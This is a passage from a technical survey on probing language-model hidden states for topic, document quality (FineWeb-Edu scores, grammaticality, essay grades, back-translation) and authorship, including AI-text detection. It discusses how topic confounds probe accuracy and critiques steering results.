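In *Topic Aware Probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) examined how much probes on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, depend on topic. Their main task was to decide whether a sentence uses a phrase idiomatically or literally. For example, "blow their own trumpet" usually refers to boasting, but it can described angels in a painting playing trumpets. The topic of the surrounding text is a strong clue, since literal uses of "trumpet" tend to occur near other words about music. They found that the models' intermediate layers encode both topic and other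 information, but that success at recognising idioms depended mainly on topic. Across a range of other probing tasks, those that depended little on topic also tended to be hard for the models.

A cross-topic test checks for this kind of help. The researcher trains a probe on texts about some topics, tests it on texts about others, and compares the result with an ordinary in-topic test, where both sets cover the same topics. *Dive into the Chasm* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2024) used probes to study the gap between the two settings and found that its size varies considerably between language models. We therefore cannot infer the size of the gap for one model from a result on another.

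Suppose a probe has to separate persuasive from neutral texts. Its training data has equal numbers of texts about gun control and gardening, and 80% of the gun control texts are persuasive while 80% of the gardening texts are neutral. A probe that detects only the topic is 80% accurate in an in-topic test. On new topics where half the texts are persuasive, its accuracy should be about 50%. If a real probe scores 85% in-topic and 70% cross-topic, it has learned something about persuasion, but 85% is too high an estimate of how well it detects persuasion.

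The 15-point gap may reflect more than reliance on topic. Persuasive writing about nuclear power may use different arguments and a different tone than persuasive writing about guns, so even a probe that ignored topic could lose accuracy. Balancing the labels within each topic isolates the shortcut better. If there are equal numbers of persuasive and neutral texts about gun control, and likewise about gardening, knowing the topic doesn't help predict the label, and the test texts still resemble the training texts. This requires enough texts with each label on every topic, which may be impossible when the labels are a newspaper's authors and only one of them covers football.

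## Probing for document quality

Studies that probe language models for document quality have used labels that have little in common. People rarely disagree about whether a text is about football, but whether they think it is good depends on what they want from it.

### Four labels for quality

| Label | Where the label comes from | What a probe trained on it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | A language model's rating of a web page | How much the page resembles school material, including its subject |
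| Essay grade | A human rater | How well a student did a set task, and anything that tends to go with high marks, such as length |
| Grammatical acceptability | Intact and deliberately damaged sentences | Whether a sentence is well formed, whatever it means |
| Human-written or back-translated | How someone produced the text | The traces that machine translation leaves |

Back-translation means machine-translating a text into another language and then back. A back-translated textbook chapter on volcanoes would still have high educational value and mostly correct grammar, but it would count as low quality under the last label. A witty film review has little educational value, although a person wrote it and its grammar is fine. Essay grades apply to neither text, because they measure how well someone answered a particular question. A layer curve for one of these labels is therefore weak evidence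 about the others.

### How a web page gets its educational score

The quality labels that Fan and colleagues used come from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for pretraining language models. It contains 1.3 trillion tokens, selected for educational value from the 15 trillion in the FineWeb collection. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the selection method.

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model, rated 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5. The prompt adds up points. A page gets the first for some basic information on educational topics, the third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school.
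2. Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, a small model that turns a text into a single vector, processed the same pages.
3. A linear regression learned to predict Llama's ratings from these vectors, using 410,000 of the pages. The weights of the embedding model stayed frozen.
4. The regression scored every page in FineWeb. The developers rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept the pages with 3 or more.

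The regression in step 3 is a linear probe, so researchers who train a probe on another language model to predict FineWeb-Edu scores are predicting the first probe's output.

High accuracy is less surprising here because, by construction, a linear probe can read the quality score perfectly from the vectors of a model with about 110 million parameters. A larger language model probably represents much of the same information, so a successful probe mainly shows that the two models represent school-like text similarly.

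Like WebOrganizer's topic labels, the score includes its classifier's mistakes. On the 50,000 pages held out of training, the regression identified pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher with an F1 score of 82%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected pages that Llama had rated 3 or higher) and recall (the share of pages Llama had rated 3 or higher that the regression selected). If precision and recall were equal, Llama would have rated 18% of the selected pages below 3.

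All pages in FineWeb-Edu have passed the filter, so a probe for grades 3, 4 and 5 only has to distinguish good pages from better ones. Rounding makes this harder, because pages with raw scores of 3.45 and 3.55 get grades 3 and 4, while pages with 3.55 and 4.45 both get grade 4. A ridge regression on the raw scores would avoid the rounding problem.

The top grade doesn't mean the best writing, either. The developers told Llama to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A page must be free of complex content to earn the fifth point, so an excellent paper on volcanoes could score lower than a worksheet about them.

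Different raters give different labels. NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier* was trained on the same text samples, but with ratings from another chat model, Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct. The Nemotron-CC dataset uses it alongside other classifiers, which helps only if their judgments differ. Other filters also resemble probes. *FineWeb HQ Classifiers* feeds averaged vectors from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, into a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, so it has the form of an MLP probe.

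### Quality filters select by topic

A filter for educational value keeps pages on some subjects more often than others. *The FineWeb Datasets* compares samples from before and after filtering and reports that the filtered sample has more pages about education and history and fewer about business, entertainment and travel.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured the size of this effect. They sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by WebOrganizer's topics and formats, then selected about 29 billion tokens with each of two filters. One was the FineWeb-Edu regression. The other, DCLM-fasttext, is a classifier that uses single words and word pairs to find text resembling a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives each category's share of the tokens, in percent:

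| Category | Whole corpus | Selected by FineWeb-Edu | Selected by DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Topic: health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Topic: entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Topic: sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Format: knowledge article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Format: product page | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

Since each filter kept about 14.5% of all tokens, we can work out its acceptance rate for a topic. FineWeb-Edu kept roughly 56% of the text on science and technology and 3% of the text on entertainment. A classifier given only a page's topic could predict fairly well whether the page would pass the filter.

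Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of the filters' benefit comes from this shift. They copied the mixture of topics and formats that each filter produces, but chose the pages within each category at random. Then they trained models with one billion parameters and averaged accuracy over nine benchmarks. Models trained on random pages from the whole corpus averaged 51.6%, compared with 54.2% for pages selected by FineWeb-Edu and 53.8% for the copy of its mixture, which is 84% of the filter's gain. For DCLM-fasttext, the copied mixture gave only 35% of the gain.

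The 84% is a share of a benchmark improvement, so it doesn't mean that topic and format determine 84% of a page's score. FineWeb-Edu also finds better pages within categories. Wettig and colleagues optimised a mixture for two of the benchmarks and then held it fixed. With that mixture, selecting pages by educational score gave 56.2%, compared with 54.6% for random selection.

A quality probe could therefore get much of its accuracy from topic. Garg's share of the available range can measure this if the floor is the $R^2$ of a predictor that gives every document its topic's average score, and the ceiling is a perfect $R^2$ of 1. With a floor of 0.4, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.7 explains half of the variation in quality between documents on the same topic, while a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.4 may be detecting only topic. The floor can also account for format if the predictor uses the average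 score for each combination of topic and format. The bias may be weaker among pages with grades 3 to 5, because Wettig and colleagues compared pages that passed the filter with the whole corpus.

A more basic problem with using benchmark results to define quality is that a page can be high-quality data for one benchmark and low-quality data for another. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection scored 1.5 points lower than the one trained on random pages. Wettig and colleagues found that scores on HellaSwag and MMLU, a test of knowledge, benefit from very different mixtures of topics.

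### Grammatical acceptability

If every good text has a bad counterpart with the same content, a probe can't use topic to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues used such pairs to study grammar. They took 50,000 English sentences from a standard linguistic corpus and old books, and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random tokens, deleting one to five tokens, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. A language model classified 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical. Linear probes learned to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies.

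Random damage is much cruder than the mistakes people make, but the probes still worked on three established benchmarks of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They did better than using the probability that the language model assigns to each sentence. Probes on the middle layers generally did best. A probe trained only on English also transferred to other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, it picked the grammatical sentence in 75% of Chinese pairs, compared with 62% for the model's probabilities.

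The ranking reversed for pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility, where the probabilities did much better than the probe. A probe of this kind would therefore probably give a high score to a page of grammatical nonsense. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with the probabilities (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark). Wettig and colleagues mention that some filters for pretraining data rely on a language model's probabilities, and such filters would select different texts than a grammar probe would.

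All of these results concern single sentences. A page can consist of perfect sentences and still be repetitive, badly organised or false.

### Human-written and back-translated text

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, also used matched pairs. They wanted to improve the training data that language models write in low-resource languages, such as Maltese and Javanese. Their high-quality examples were human-written texts in 11 languages, and their low-quality examples were the same texts after two rounds of back-translation. One of their two sources consists of sentences that professionals had translated into each language, so many of the human-written texts are themselves translations.

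A logistic regression was fitted at each layer of four models to predict document quality from the hidden states, which were averaged over all tokens and then rescaled to unit length. Accuracy was well above 50% from the first layer. It peaked at about 75% at layer 17 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and at 76% at layer 22 of the larger Gemma-2-27B. In Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed near 77% from layer 35 to layer 40, about halfway through the network.

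The probe detects something subtler than topic, since both versions of a text have the same content. But its accuracy is only 0.77, so it misclassifies nearly a quarter of the texts. It may also be detecting features specific to NLLB, a compact model and the only translation system Cegin and colleagues used. It is unclear whether the probe would also recognise text by a careless human writer.

They then used this contrast for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states while it generates text. Their quality vector is the mean hidden state of the human texts minus the mean hidden state of the back-translated ones, computed separately for each language and layer. The steered models wrote short labelled texts, on which Cegin and colleagues trained a small classifier for topic or sentiment. They measured success by how well this classifier did on real texts. The table gives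 the average gain in F1 over unsteered generation, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no examples:

| Model | Steering at about 21% depth | Steering at about 48% depth | Steering at about 74% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.55 | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.29 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.70 | 2.88 | 2.60 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.53 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

Steering worked best at the early layer in all four models, although the probes were most accurate at a later layer. So the layer where a quality signal is easiest to read is not necessarily the best one for changing the output.

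These gains are somewhat too high because Cegin and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of four steering strengths for every combination of language, task and layer, while the unsteered model had no comparable setting to tune. Early steering helped in 98% of cases with the chosen strengths, but in 80% with a single strength per layer and model.

It is also doubtful that the gains are due to quality. Cegin and colleagues tested a second vector, which points from the average of the other languages to the target language, and it helped almost as much. In the Llama models, the quality and language vectors pointed in nearly the same direction for Amharic, Hebrew and Maltese and in nearly opposite directions for the other eight languages. The paper concludes that the quality vector is generally independent of language, but vectors that point in nearly opposite directions lie almost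 on the same line, so they are far from independent.

Steering in either direction raised F1. For Slovak, one of the languages with opposite vectors, the gains at the early layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 4.31 points with the quality vector and 4.01 with the language vector. If the vectors are opposites, steering either way helped about equally. The simplest explanation is that a moderate disturbance makes the generated texts more varied, which helps the classifier. Cegin and colleagues found that steering generally made the texts more diverse when the prompt had no examples. Fluency ratings from a language model changed little, and more often fell slightly than rose. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show whether the direction matters.

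### Essay grades across questions

One advantage of essay grades is that trained people assign them. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) probed six language models using a public collection of student essays on eight questions. To test whether the probes generalize, they trained them on essays about seven of the questions and tested them on essays about the eighth.

They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones:

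$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays with human grade $i$ and predicted grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Each probe was a ridge regression on the output of a single attention head instead of the whole hidden state. The best head in Qwen3-8B reached an average kappa of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier system in the comparison. However, Chi and colleagues picked the best head by its score on the test essays. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 heads, so luck accounts for part of that lead, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not show their method to be better. The result does suggest that some of what makes an essay good carries over from one question to another.

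What the model receives besides the essay makes a large difference. These are the average kappas for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Input | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Question, essay and an instruction to evaluate it | 0.652 |
| Essay and instruction | 0.576 |
| Question and essay | 0.541 |
| Essay only | 0.527 |

Because the instruction comes after the essay, it cannot affect the hidden states of the essay's own tokens in a causal model. It only adds later positions, where attention can collect information relevant to the grade. Chi and colleagues take their vectors from the last of these positions. Probes on a model that processes a document without an instruction to judge it, like those of Fan and colleagues, correspond to the last row. Their accuracy may understate how well the same model can assess the document when given such an instruction.

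MLP probes did worse than linear ones. For Qwen3-8B, their average kappa was 0.554, against 0.654 for linear probes. Chi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models encode essay traits linearly. But an MLP can approximate a linear probe, so its lower score must come from how it was trained or from overfitting to the seven training questions. The linear probes' good results are already evidence that the traits are linearly accessible, and the MLP's lower score adds little to that evidence.

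Even among essays, quality is not a single property. When Chi and colleagues left question 7 out of the training data, agreement on spelling and punctuation conventions for question 8 rose by 23%. The probe had evidently learned a standard from the essays on question 7 that did not fit those on question 8.

### *Inside the Scorer*

The most thorough study of essay grades inside language models is *Inside the Scorer* by Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026). They probed 25 base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, ranging from 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters. The texts were 75 responses to an English test for college students in Taiwan. They put each response in a prompt that asked for a grade, then probed the hidden state at the final token, just before the model would write its answer.

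They fitted a ridge regression for every model, layer and task, and evaluated it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each response's grade with a probe trained on all the others. They then compared the best layer with 1,000 runs on shuffled grades and multiplied the resulting $p$-value by the number of layers to correct for picking the best one.

| Task | Responses | Average length in words | Mean peak $R^2$ | Range of peak $R^2$ | Models above the corrected null |
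|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 | 0.432 | 0.007 to 0.702 | 9 of 25 |
| Emails giving an opinion | 24 | 117 | 0.633 | 0.413 to 0.877 | 22 of 25 |
| Essay | 30 | 214 | 0.773 | 0.605 to 0.858 | 25 of 25 |

Longer tasks had clearer signals, but we can't conclude that models represent the quality of short texts poorly. Huang and colleagues point out that the short-answer task also had the fewest responses and a coarser grading scale. Their significance test was very strict. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible $p$-value is about 0.001, or 0.04 after correction for 40 layers. If a single shuffled run matched the real result, the corrected value would double to 0.08 and the model would fail the test. Without the correction, 24 of the 25 models passed on short answers.

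The shuffled-grade baseline does not show how much of the signal comes from text length. If better students write more, a regression on word count would be a more demanding baseline.

The signal usually weakened towards the end of the network. The median drop in $R^2$ from the best layer to the last was 34%, and in 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, the probe on the last layer did worse than always predicting the average grade. Part of the drop in $R^2$ comes from comparing the best of many layers with a fixed one.

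#### Directions for each criterion

Human raters grade this test on six criteria, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. To test whether the models represent these criteria separately, Huang and colleagues took 26 good responses and had Llama 3.3 write versions that were each worse on one criterion, for instance by removing the words that connect sentences. Two trained raters independently identified the intended criterion in all 104 altered texts. For each criterion, subtracting the mean hidden state of the altered texts from that of the originals gives a direction.

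In the two longer tasks, the directions were partly distinct. After correction for noise, the directions for grammar and vocabulary had a cosine similarity of 0.49, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Those for grammar and the relevance of arguments had a similarity of −0.10. In the short answers, grammar and spelling had a similarity of 1.00. The alterations may explain this, because a text with deliberately bad spelling also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences.

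#### Steering the grade

Huang and colleagues next tested whether each direction controls its own criterion. They added a direction to the hidden states at one layer while the model graded an altered response, and measured the effect on the model's expected grade, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability it gives to grade $k$. If the grammar direction controls the judgement of grammar, adding it should raise the grade of a response with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction does.

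For five of the six criteria, adding the direction that matched the criterion raised the expected grade, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But over 74,304 comparisons, the matching direction raised the grade by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74% of the effect. For the four criteria with both a change in grade and reliable measurements, none of the 10 possible comparisons showed a detectable advantage for the matching direction.

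Each direction is based on only 5 to 12 pairs of texts, so noise could hide some specificity. But in the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the advantage rose only to 8.3%. Overlap between directions does not explain the result either. When Huang and colleagues removed what two directions had in common, both remainders still raised the grade, by almost the same amount.

Huang and colleagues also steered the models with the direction that their probe had learned from the human grades. This raised the expected grade by 0.13 points, and at every steering strength it raised the grade less than the directions for individual criteria did. They suggest that the models' grades may depend more on surface features such as spelling than on the quality signal that the probe detects.

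The direction for the overall grade may have a weaker effect simply because of how it was computed. It comes from a regression, while the directions for the criteria are differences between means. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for probing and steering on truthfulness and sentiment, and found that steering worked best with directions closer to the difference between two means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

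The models graded poorly, with a median correlation of 0.41 between their grades and the human ones. Weak grading does not seem to explain the lack of separate control, because the matching direction's advantage was only 1.9% even in the seven models with correlations of at least 0.6. All of these are base models, though, and models trained to grade essays might behave differently.

The models may also be imitating human raters, whose overall impression of a text influences their marks on each criterion (a halo effect). Huang and colleagues had only overall grades, so they could not check whether marks on their criteria rise and fall together. The essays that Chi and colleagues used do have separate human marks for traits such as content and organisation. The directions for different traits were also very similar in that study, with average cosine similarities above 0.8 in all three models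 compared, for five of the eight questions. Chi and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the human marks. This explanation would have direct support if the traits with the most similar directions were also those with the most strongly correlated human marks.

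## Probing for authorship

Authorship labels are usually more reliable than topic or quality labels, because a newspaper records who wrote each article and an experimenter knows which texts came from a language model. It is harder to know what a probe has learned from them, because writers differ in subject, genre and opinion as well as style, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

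### Four questions about authorship

| Question | Usual name | What a probe can use instead of style |
|---|---|---|
| Which of $N$ known authors wrote this text? | Authorship attribution | Each author's usual subjects and genres |
| Did the same person write these two texts? | Same-author verification | Whether the two texts share a subject |
| Did a human or an AI write this text? | AI-text detection | Length, subject, traces of one particular AI model or prompt |
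| What style is this text in? | Style classification | A few words that define the label |

*Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (Setzu, Corbara and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between attribution, same-author verification, and deciding whether a particular candidate, such as Dante, wrote a text.

Success at one authorship task is weak evidence of success at the others. An attribution probe has one class per author, so it can't identify writers outside its training data, whereas a same-author probe can compare texts by two authors it wasn't trained on. A human-or-AI probe puts all human writers into one class, so it should not depend on most of the features that an attribution probe uses to tell them apart.

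### Authors and style

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. Setzu and colleagues state its underlying assumption, that small habits such as punctuation and the choice of prepositions stay roughly constant across an author's work but vary between authors. If this were exactly true, an author's name would be a perfect label for a style.

People's writing style changes with the topic. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes an analysis by Mikros and Argiri of Greek newspaper articles by two authors who both wrote about culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "but") varied significantly with the topic. The author who wrote the longer sentences on one topic wrote the shorter ones on the other. A probe that had learned to distinguish these authors by sentence length in culture articles would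 confuse them in politics articles.

An author's name is only a proxy for style, because it also reflects things other than style, such as favourite subjects, and groups together the different styles that one person uses.

Researchers can probe style more directly by changing the wording of a text and keeping its content fixed. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two versions. One version had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and words like "we" and "lovely", which linguists have found are more common in women's language. The other was more direct. Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations, averaged over tokens, distinguished the versions with 96.2% accuracy at layer 1 and 98.8% at layer 5, and accuracy stayed above 96% through the last layer.

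Accuracy was only about 50% at layer 0, the token embeddings. This is hard to explain, because a linear probe on averaged embeddings classifies text by word frequency, and the two versions were designed to differ in their words. The jump from layer 0 to layer 1 is therefore poor evidence that the first layer computes style. Counting the words that define the two versions would probably work nearly as well as the probe.

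### The Guardian corpus

*On the Robustness of Authorship Attribution Based on Character N-gram Features* (Stamatatos, 2013) provides the standard data for separating authorship from topic. The corpus has 844 opinion articles on four subjects and 160 book reviews, which 13 Guardian writers published between 1999 and 2009. Stamatatos left out articles with several authors and opinion articles that the newspaper had filed under more than one main subject. Since one newspaper edited all the texts, differences between authors are unlikely to come from house style.

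The opinion articles are very unevenly distributed. The corpus identifies authors by initials, and JF and GM are Jonathan Freedland and George Monbiot.

| Author | Politics | Society | World | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JF | 9 | 1 | 100 | 16 |
| GM | 6 | 3 | 41 | 3 |
| SH | 100 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| PT | 17 | 36 | 12 | 5 |
| MR | 8 | 12 | 23 | 24 |
| Eight others | 114 | 37 | 196 | 65 |
| Total | 254 | 94 | 377 | 119 |

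An article's subject partly identifies its writer, even without any information about style. A classifier that always predicts JF, the most prolific author, is right for 126 of 844 articles, or 15%. One that uses only the subject, predicting SH for politics, PT for society, JF for world affairs and MR for the UK, is right for 100 + 36 + 100 + 24 = 260 articles, or 31%.

A random split puts articles on every subject into both the training set and the test set, so a probe can identify authors by their subjects. It can probably do much better than 31%, because real subjects are far narrower than these four. A few names are enough to recognise a columnist who writes every month about the same war or minister. Stamatatos warns that tests with the same topics in training and test data may overestimate how well a method works in realistic cases. The perfect accuracy of Fan and colleagues' probes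 on 13 Guardian authors is hard to interpret for the same reason.

In a cross-topic split, the training articles might all be about politics and the test articles all about society. A probe then cannot use the subject to tell the authors apart, and learning each author's favourite political themes is of little help. Hugging Face hosts the corpus as *guardian_authorship*, with ready-made cross-topic splits. Stamatatos notes that the politics articles have more in common with those on the world and the UK than with those on society, so training on politics and testing on society is a stricter test than testing on the world or the UK.

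### How far accuracy falls across topics

The survey of domain shift reports results from another corpus, in which 21 people each wrote about the same six topics in several genres. For chat messages, a classifier using lexical features identified the author 25.7% of the time when training and test texts shared a topic, and 13.1% when they did not. Random guessing would be right 4.8% of the time, so changing the topic removed about 60% of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

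Training on several topics can reverse the drop. With character n-grams, accuracy on chat messages was 39.2% within a topic, but 57.5% when the classifier trained on several other topics. Part of this gain comes from having more training texts, but with the number held at four per author, training on several topics still beat training on one in all 24 cross-topic comparisons. This is probably because features tied to one topic stop being useful once the training texts vary in topic. A probe for authorship should therefore train on texts about as many topics as possible and be tested on a topic it has not seen.

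Accuracy may fall because the classifier relies on topic or because an author's style changes with the topic, as in the Greek newspapers. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) introduces a data split that helps separate these explanations.

1. Divide the authors into two groups of equal size.
2. Train on articles about topic 1 by the first group and articles about topic 2 by the second.
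3. Test on articles about topic 2 by the first group and articles about topic 1 by the second.
4. Count the errors that name an author from the wrong group separately from those that name a wrong author from the right group.

With six authors in each group, a classifier that guesses at random is right 8% of the time, predicts a wrong author from the right group 42% of the time, and predicts an author from the wrong group 50% of the time. A classifier that relies entirely on topic always predicts an author from the wrong group. Choosing the wrong group more than 50% of the time is therefore a sign that the classifier relies on topic, while errors within the right group suggest that the features do not capture style well enough.

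Altakrori and colleagues applied this to a new version of the Guardian corpus with 508 articles, about ten per author on each topic. They had found that some articles in the commonly used version were filed under the wrong topic or written by someone other than the 13 authors, and that some still contained formatting and metadata from the newspaper's website. A probe could identify an author from that formatting and metadata alone.

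One of their methods trained a classification layer on the frozen outputs of BERT or RoBERTa, which is a probe, though they did not call it one. Simple word n-grams beat both models. Features based on grammar, such as sequences of parts of speech, were the least affected by the change of topic. These results do not show that BERT and RoBERTa lack a usable representation of style, because each training set had only about 120 articles, which is very few for vectors with hundreds of coordinates, and the classifiers used only the output of the last layer.

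In other collections, authors are recognisable across topics even with crude methods. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) compared 942 reports by 36 analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. It measured how similar the reports were in their three-character sequences:

| Pair of reports | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
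| Same author, same topic | 0.82 |
| Same author, different topic | 0.83 |
| Different author, same topic | 0.72 |
| Different author, different topic | 0.70 |

In this collection, sharing an author matters much more than sharing a topic. When the paper excluded reports by the same author on the same topic, a report's nearest neighbour had the same author in 59% of cases and the same topic in 16%. This may be partly because analysts reuse passages or have related interests that span two official topic areas. Still, the size of the topic confound clearly differs between collections, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

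### *Layered Insights*

If subject matter and style are easiest to decode from different layers, the choice of layer should affect how well attribution works on new kinds of text. Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Layered Insights* with a small six-layer RoBERTa model. An existing system, LUAR, fine-tunes this model and compares authors using only the last layer. Their version, MultiLUAR, adds a separate linear projection for the token embeddings and for each of the six layers.

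Training pulls texts by the same author together and pushes texts by different authors apart in all seven projected spaces. To compare two authors, the system calculates a similarity in each space and combines the seven values. The data were Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction. The score is the percentage of cases in which the correct author is among the eight most similar candidates:

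| Training data | Test data | LUAR (last layer) | MultiLUAR (all layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 69.7 | 67.9 |
| Reddit | Amazon | 71.8 | 72.6 |
| Reddit | Fan fiction | 42.5 | 43.3 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 82.5 | 84.7 |
| Amazon | Reddit | 22.7 | 26.9 |
| Amazon | Fan fiction | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 55.4 | 51.8 |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 14.6 | 21.1 |
| Fan fiction | Amazon | 37.1 | 56.7 |

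Using all layers improved all six results on kinds of text the systems weren't trained on, but only one of the three results on the kinds they were trained on. The gains were largest for the system trained on fan fiction and small for the one trained on Reddit comments, which are more varied.

Alshomary and colleagues then removed one layer at a time from the comparison. For the system trained on fan fiction, removing the embeddings or any of the first three layers lowered the scores on Reddit and Amazon but raised them on fan fiction. Removing any of the last three layers lowered the score on fan fiction. The early layers of this system therefore helped it generalise to other kinds of text, while the late layers had specialised in the training data. The other two systems showed a similar but less regular pattern.

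When Alshomary and colleagues trained the fan fiction system without the token embeddings, its score on Amazon reviews fell from 56.7 to 53.0. Word choice may therefore account for much of what identifies a writer across genres.

The training changed all of the model's weights and optimised every layer to separate authors, so these results are not layer curves for an ordinary language model. But they show that the best layer for attribution can depend on the test data. A researcher who picks a layer using an in-domain test could choose one that generalises poorly.

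### Genre and grammar in Latin texts

Setzu and colleagues had earlier used probes to find out what an attribution model relies on. They fine-tuned a Latin RoBERTa model to attribute passages of ten sentences to five medieval authors, including Dante and Boccaccio. It was 97.8% accurate, slightly below the 98.9% of a linear classifier on character n-grams. They then trained logistic regressions on its internal vectors to predict other properties of the passages:

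| Property | F1 |
|---|---|
| Genre (letters or literary works) | 0.98 |
| Presence of particular part-of-speech sequences | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| Pattern of function words (six groups) | 0.62 |
| Pattern of word lengths (six groups) | 0.49 |

Setzu and colleagues warn that the genre result could mean that the model recognises authors by the genre they write in. But genre would also be easy to decode if the model separated the authors purely by style, because only Dante and Boccaccio have texts in both genres and each of the other three authors has texts in only one. The passages were also split at random, so passages from the same work could be in both the training set and the test set, and the high accuracy may partly come from recognising particular works.

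### *Represented but misread*

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether language models represent the difference between human and AI text, and whether they use it when someone asks them. The study covers six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus series, and their post-trained versions. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The texts are all German:

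| Corpus | Human texts | AI texts | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages, cut to 25 words | 61 | 239 | 61 student messages |
| Newspaper segments | 38 | 65 | 14 articles |
| Summaries of textbook chapters | 119 | 119 | 119 chapters |

The AI texts cover the same topics as the human ones, and some imitate the writer's style. All analyses use grouped splits, which keep each human text and the AI texts based on it together in either the training or the test set, so a probe cannot score higher by recognising a topic.

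#### Probes and baselines

Laubrock put each text in a prompt asking whether a human or an AI had written it, then fitted linear probes to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. The median $d'$ was 1.35 on the chat messages, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.83. It was 2.66 on the newspaper segments and 3.70 on the textbook summaries, where it was close to the highest value possible with that sample size.

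The baselines did at least as well as the layer probes. On the chat messages, a classifier using word frequencies had a $d'$ of 1.73, and a probe on the average token embedding had 1.48. On the other two corpora, word frequencies separated the classes almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. The hidden states contain a readable signal about AI authorship, but nothing in these results suggests that the layers add information beyond what the vocabulary provides.

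The newspaper result is also limited because one local journalist wrote all the human articles and GPT-5.4 wrote all the AI ones. Grouping by article keeps training and test topics separate, but the same two writers appear in every training and test set. A probe could therefore succeed by learning this journalist's style, which is closer to authorship attribution than to AI-text detection.

#### A single authorship direction

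If language models had a general representation of AI authorship, a probe trained on one kind of text should work on another. When Laubrock applied the newspaper probes to the chat messages, human messages tended to get higher AI scores than AI messages. In the Gemma 3 models, the median $d'$ was −0.46 for probes at the end of the prompt and −0.48 for probes on the mean over the text's own tokens. In Qwen3, the corresponding values were −0.48 and −0.60.

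A little geometry shows how this can happen. For each corpus, let $\delta$ be the mean hidden state of the AI texts minus the mean hidden state of the human texts. A simple probe for news scores a text by its position along $\delta_{\text{news}}$. On the chat messages, its performance is

$$d' = \cos\theta \cdot \frac{\lVert \delta_{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\sigma}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta_{\text{news}}$ and $\delta_{\text{chat}}$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the chat messages of one class along $\delta_{\text{news}}$. If the angle is more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative and the probe ranks the messages inversely. Laubrock reports a cosine of about −0.2. If the distance between the chat means were three standard deviations, this would give a $d'$ of −0.6.

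However, the two directions are not exact opposites. Probes trained on the chat messages worked weakly but correctly on the newspaper segments, with a median $d'$ between 0.37 and 0.87. With the simple probe above, both transfers would have the same sign, because the angle is the same either way. Logistic regression also accounts for how the coordinates vary together, so its results can differ between the two transfers.

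The reversal seems to come from the texts themselves. Classifiers trained on word and character n-grams from other German news, written by many journalists, also ranked the chat messages inversely, with a $d'$ of about −0.5, so the peculiarities of the one local journalist cannot fully explain it. Individual features can also change sign. By one measure of formality, the AI texts were less formal than the human ones in the chats and newspaper segments but more formal in the textbook summaries.

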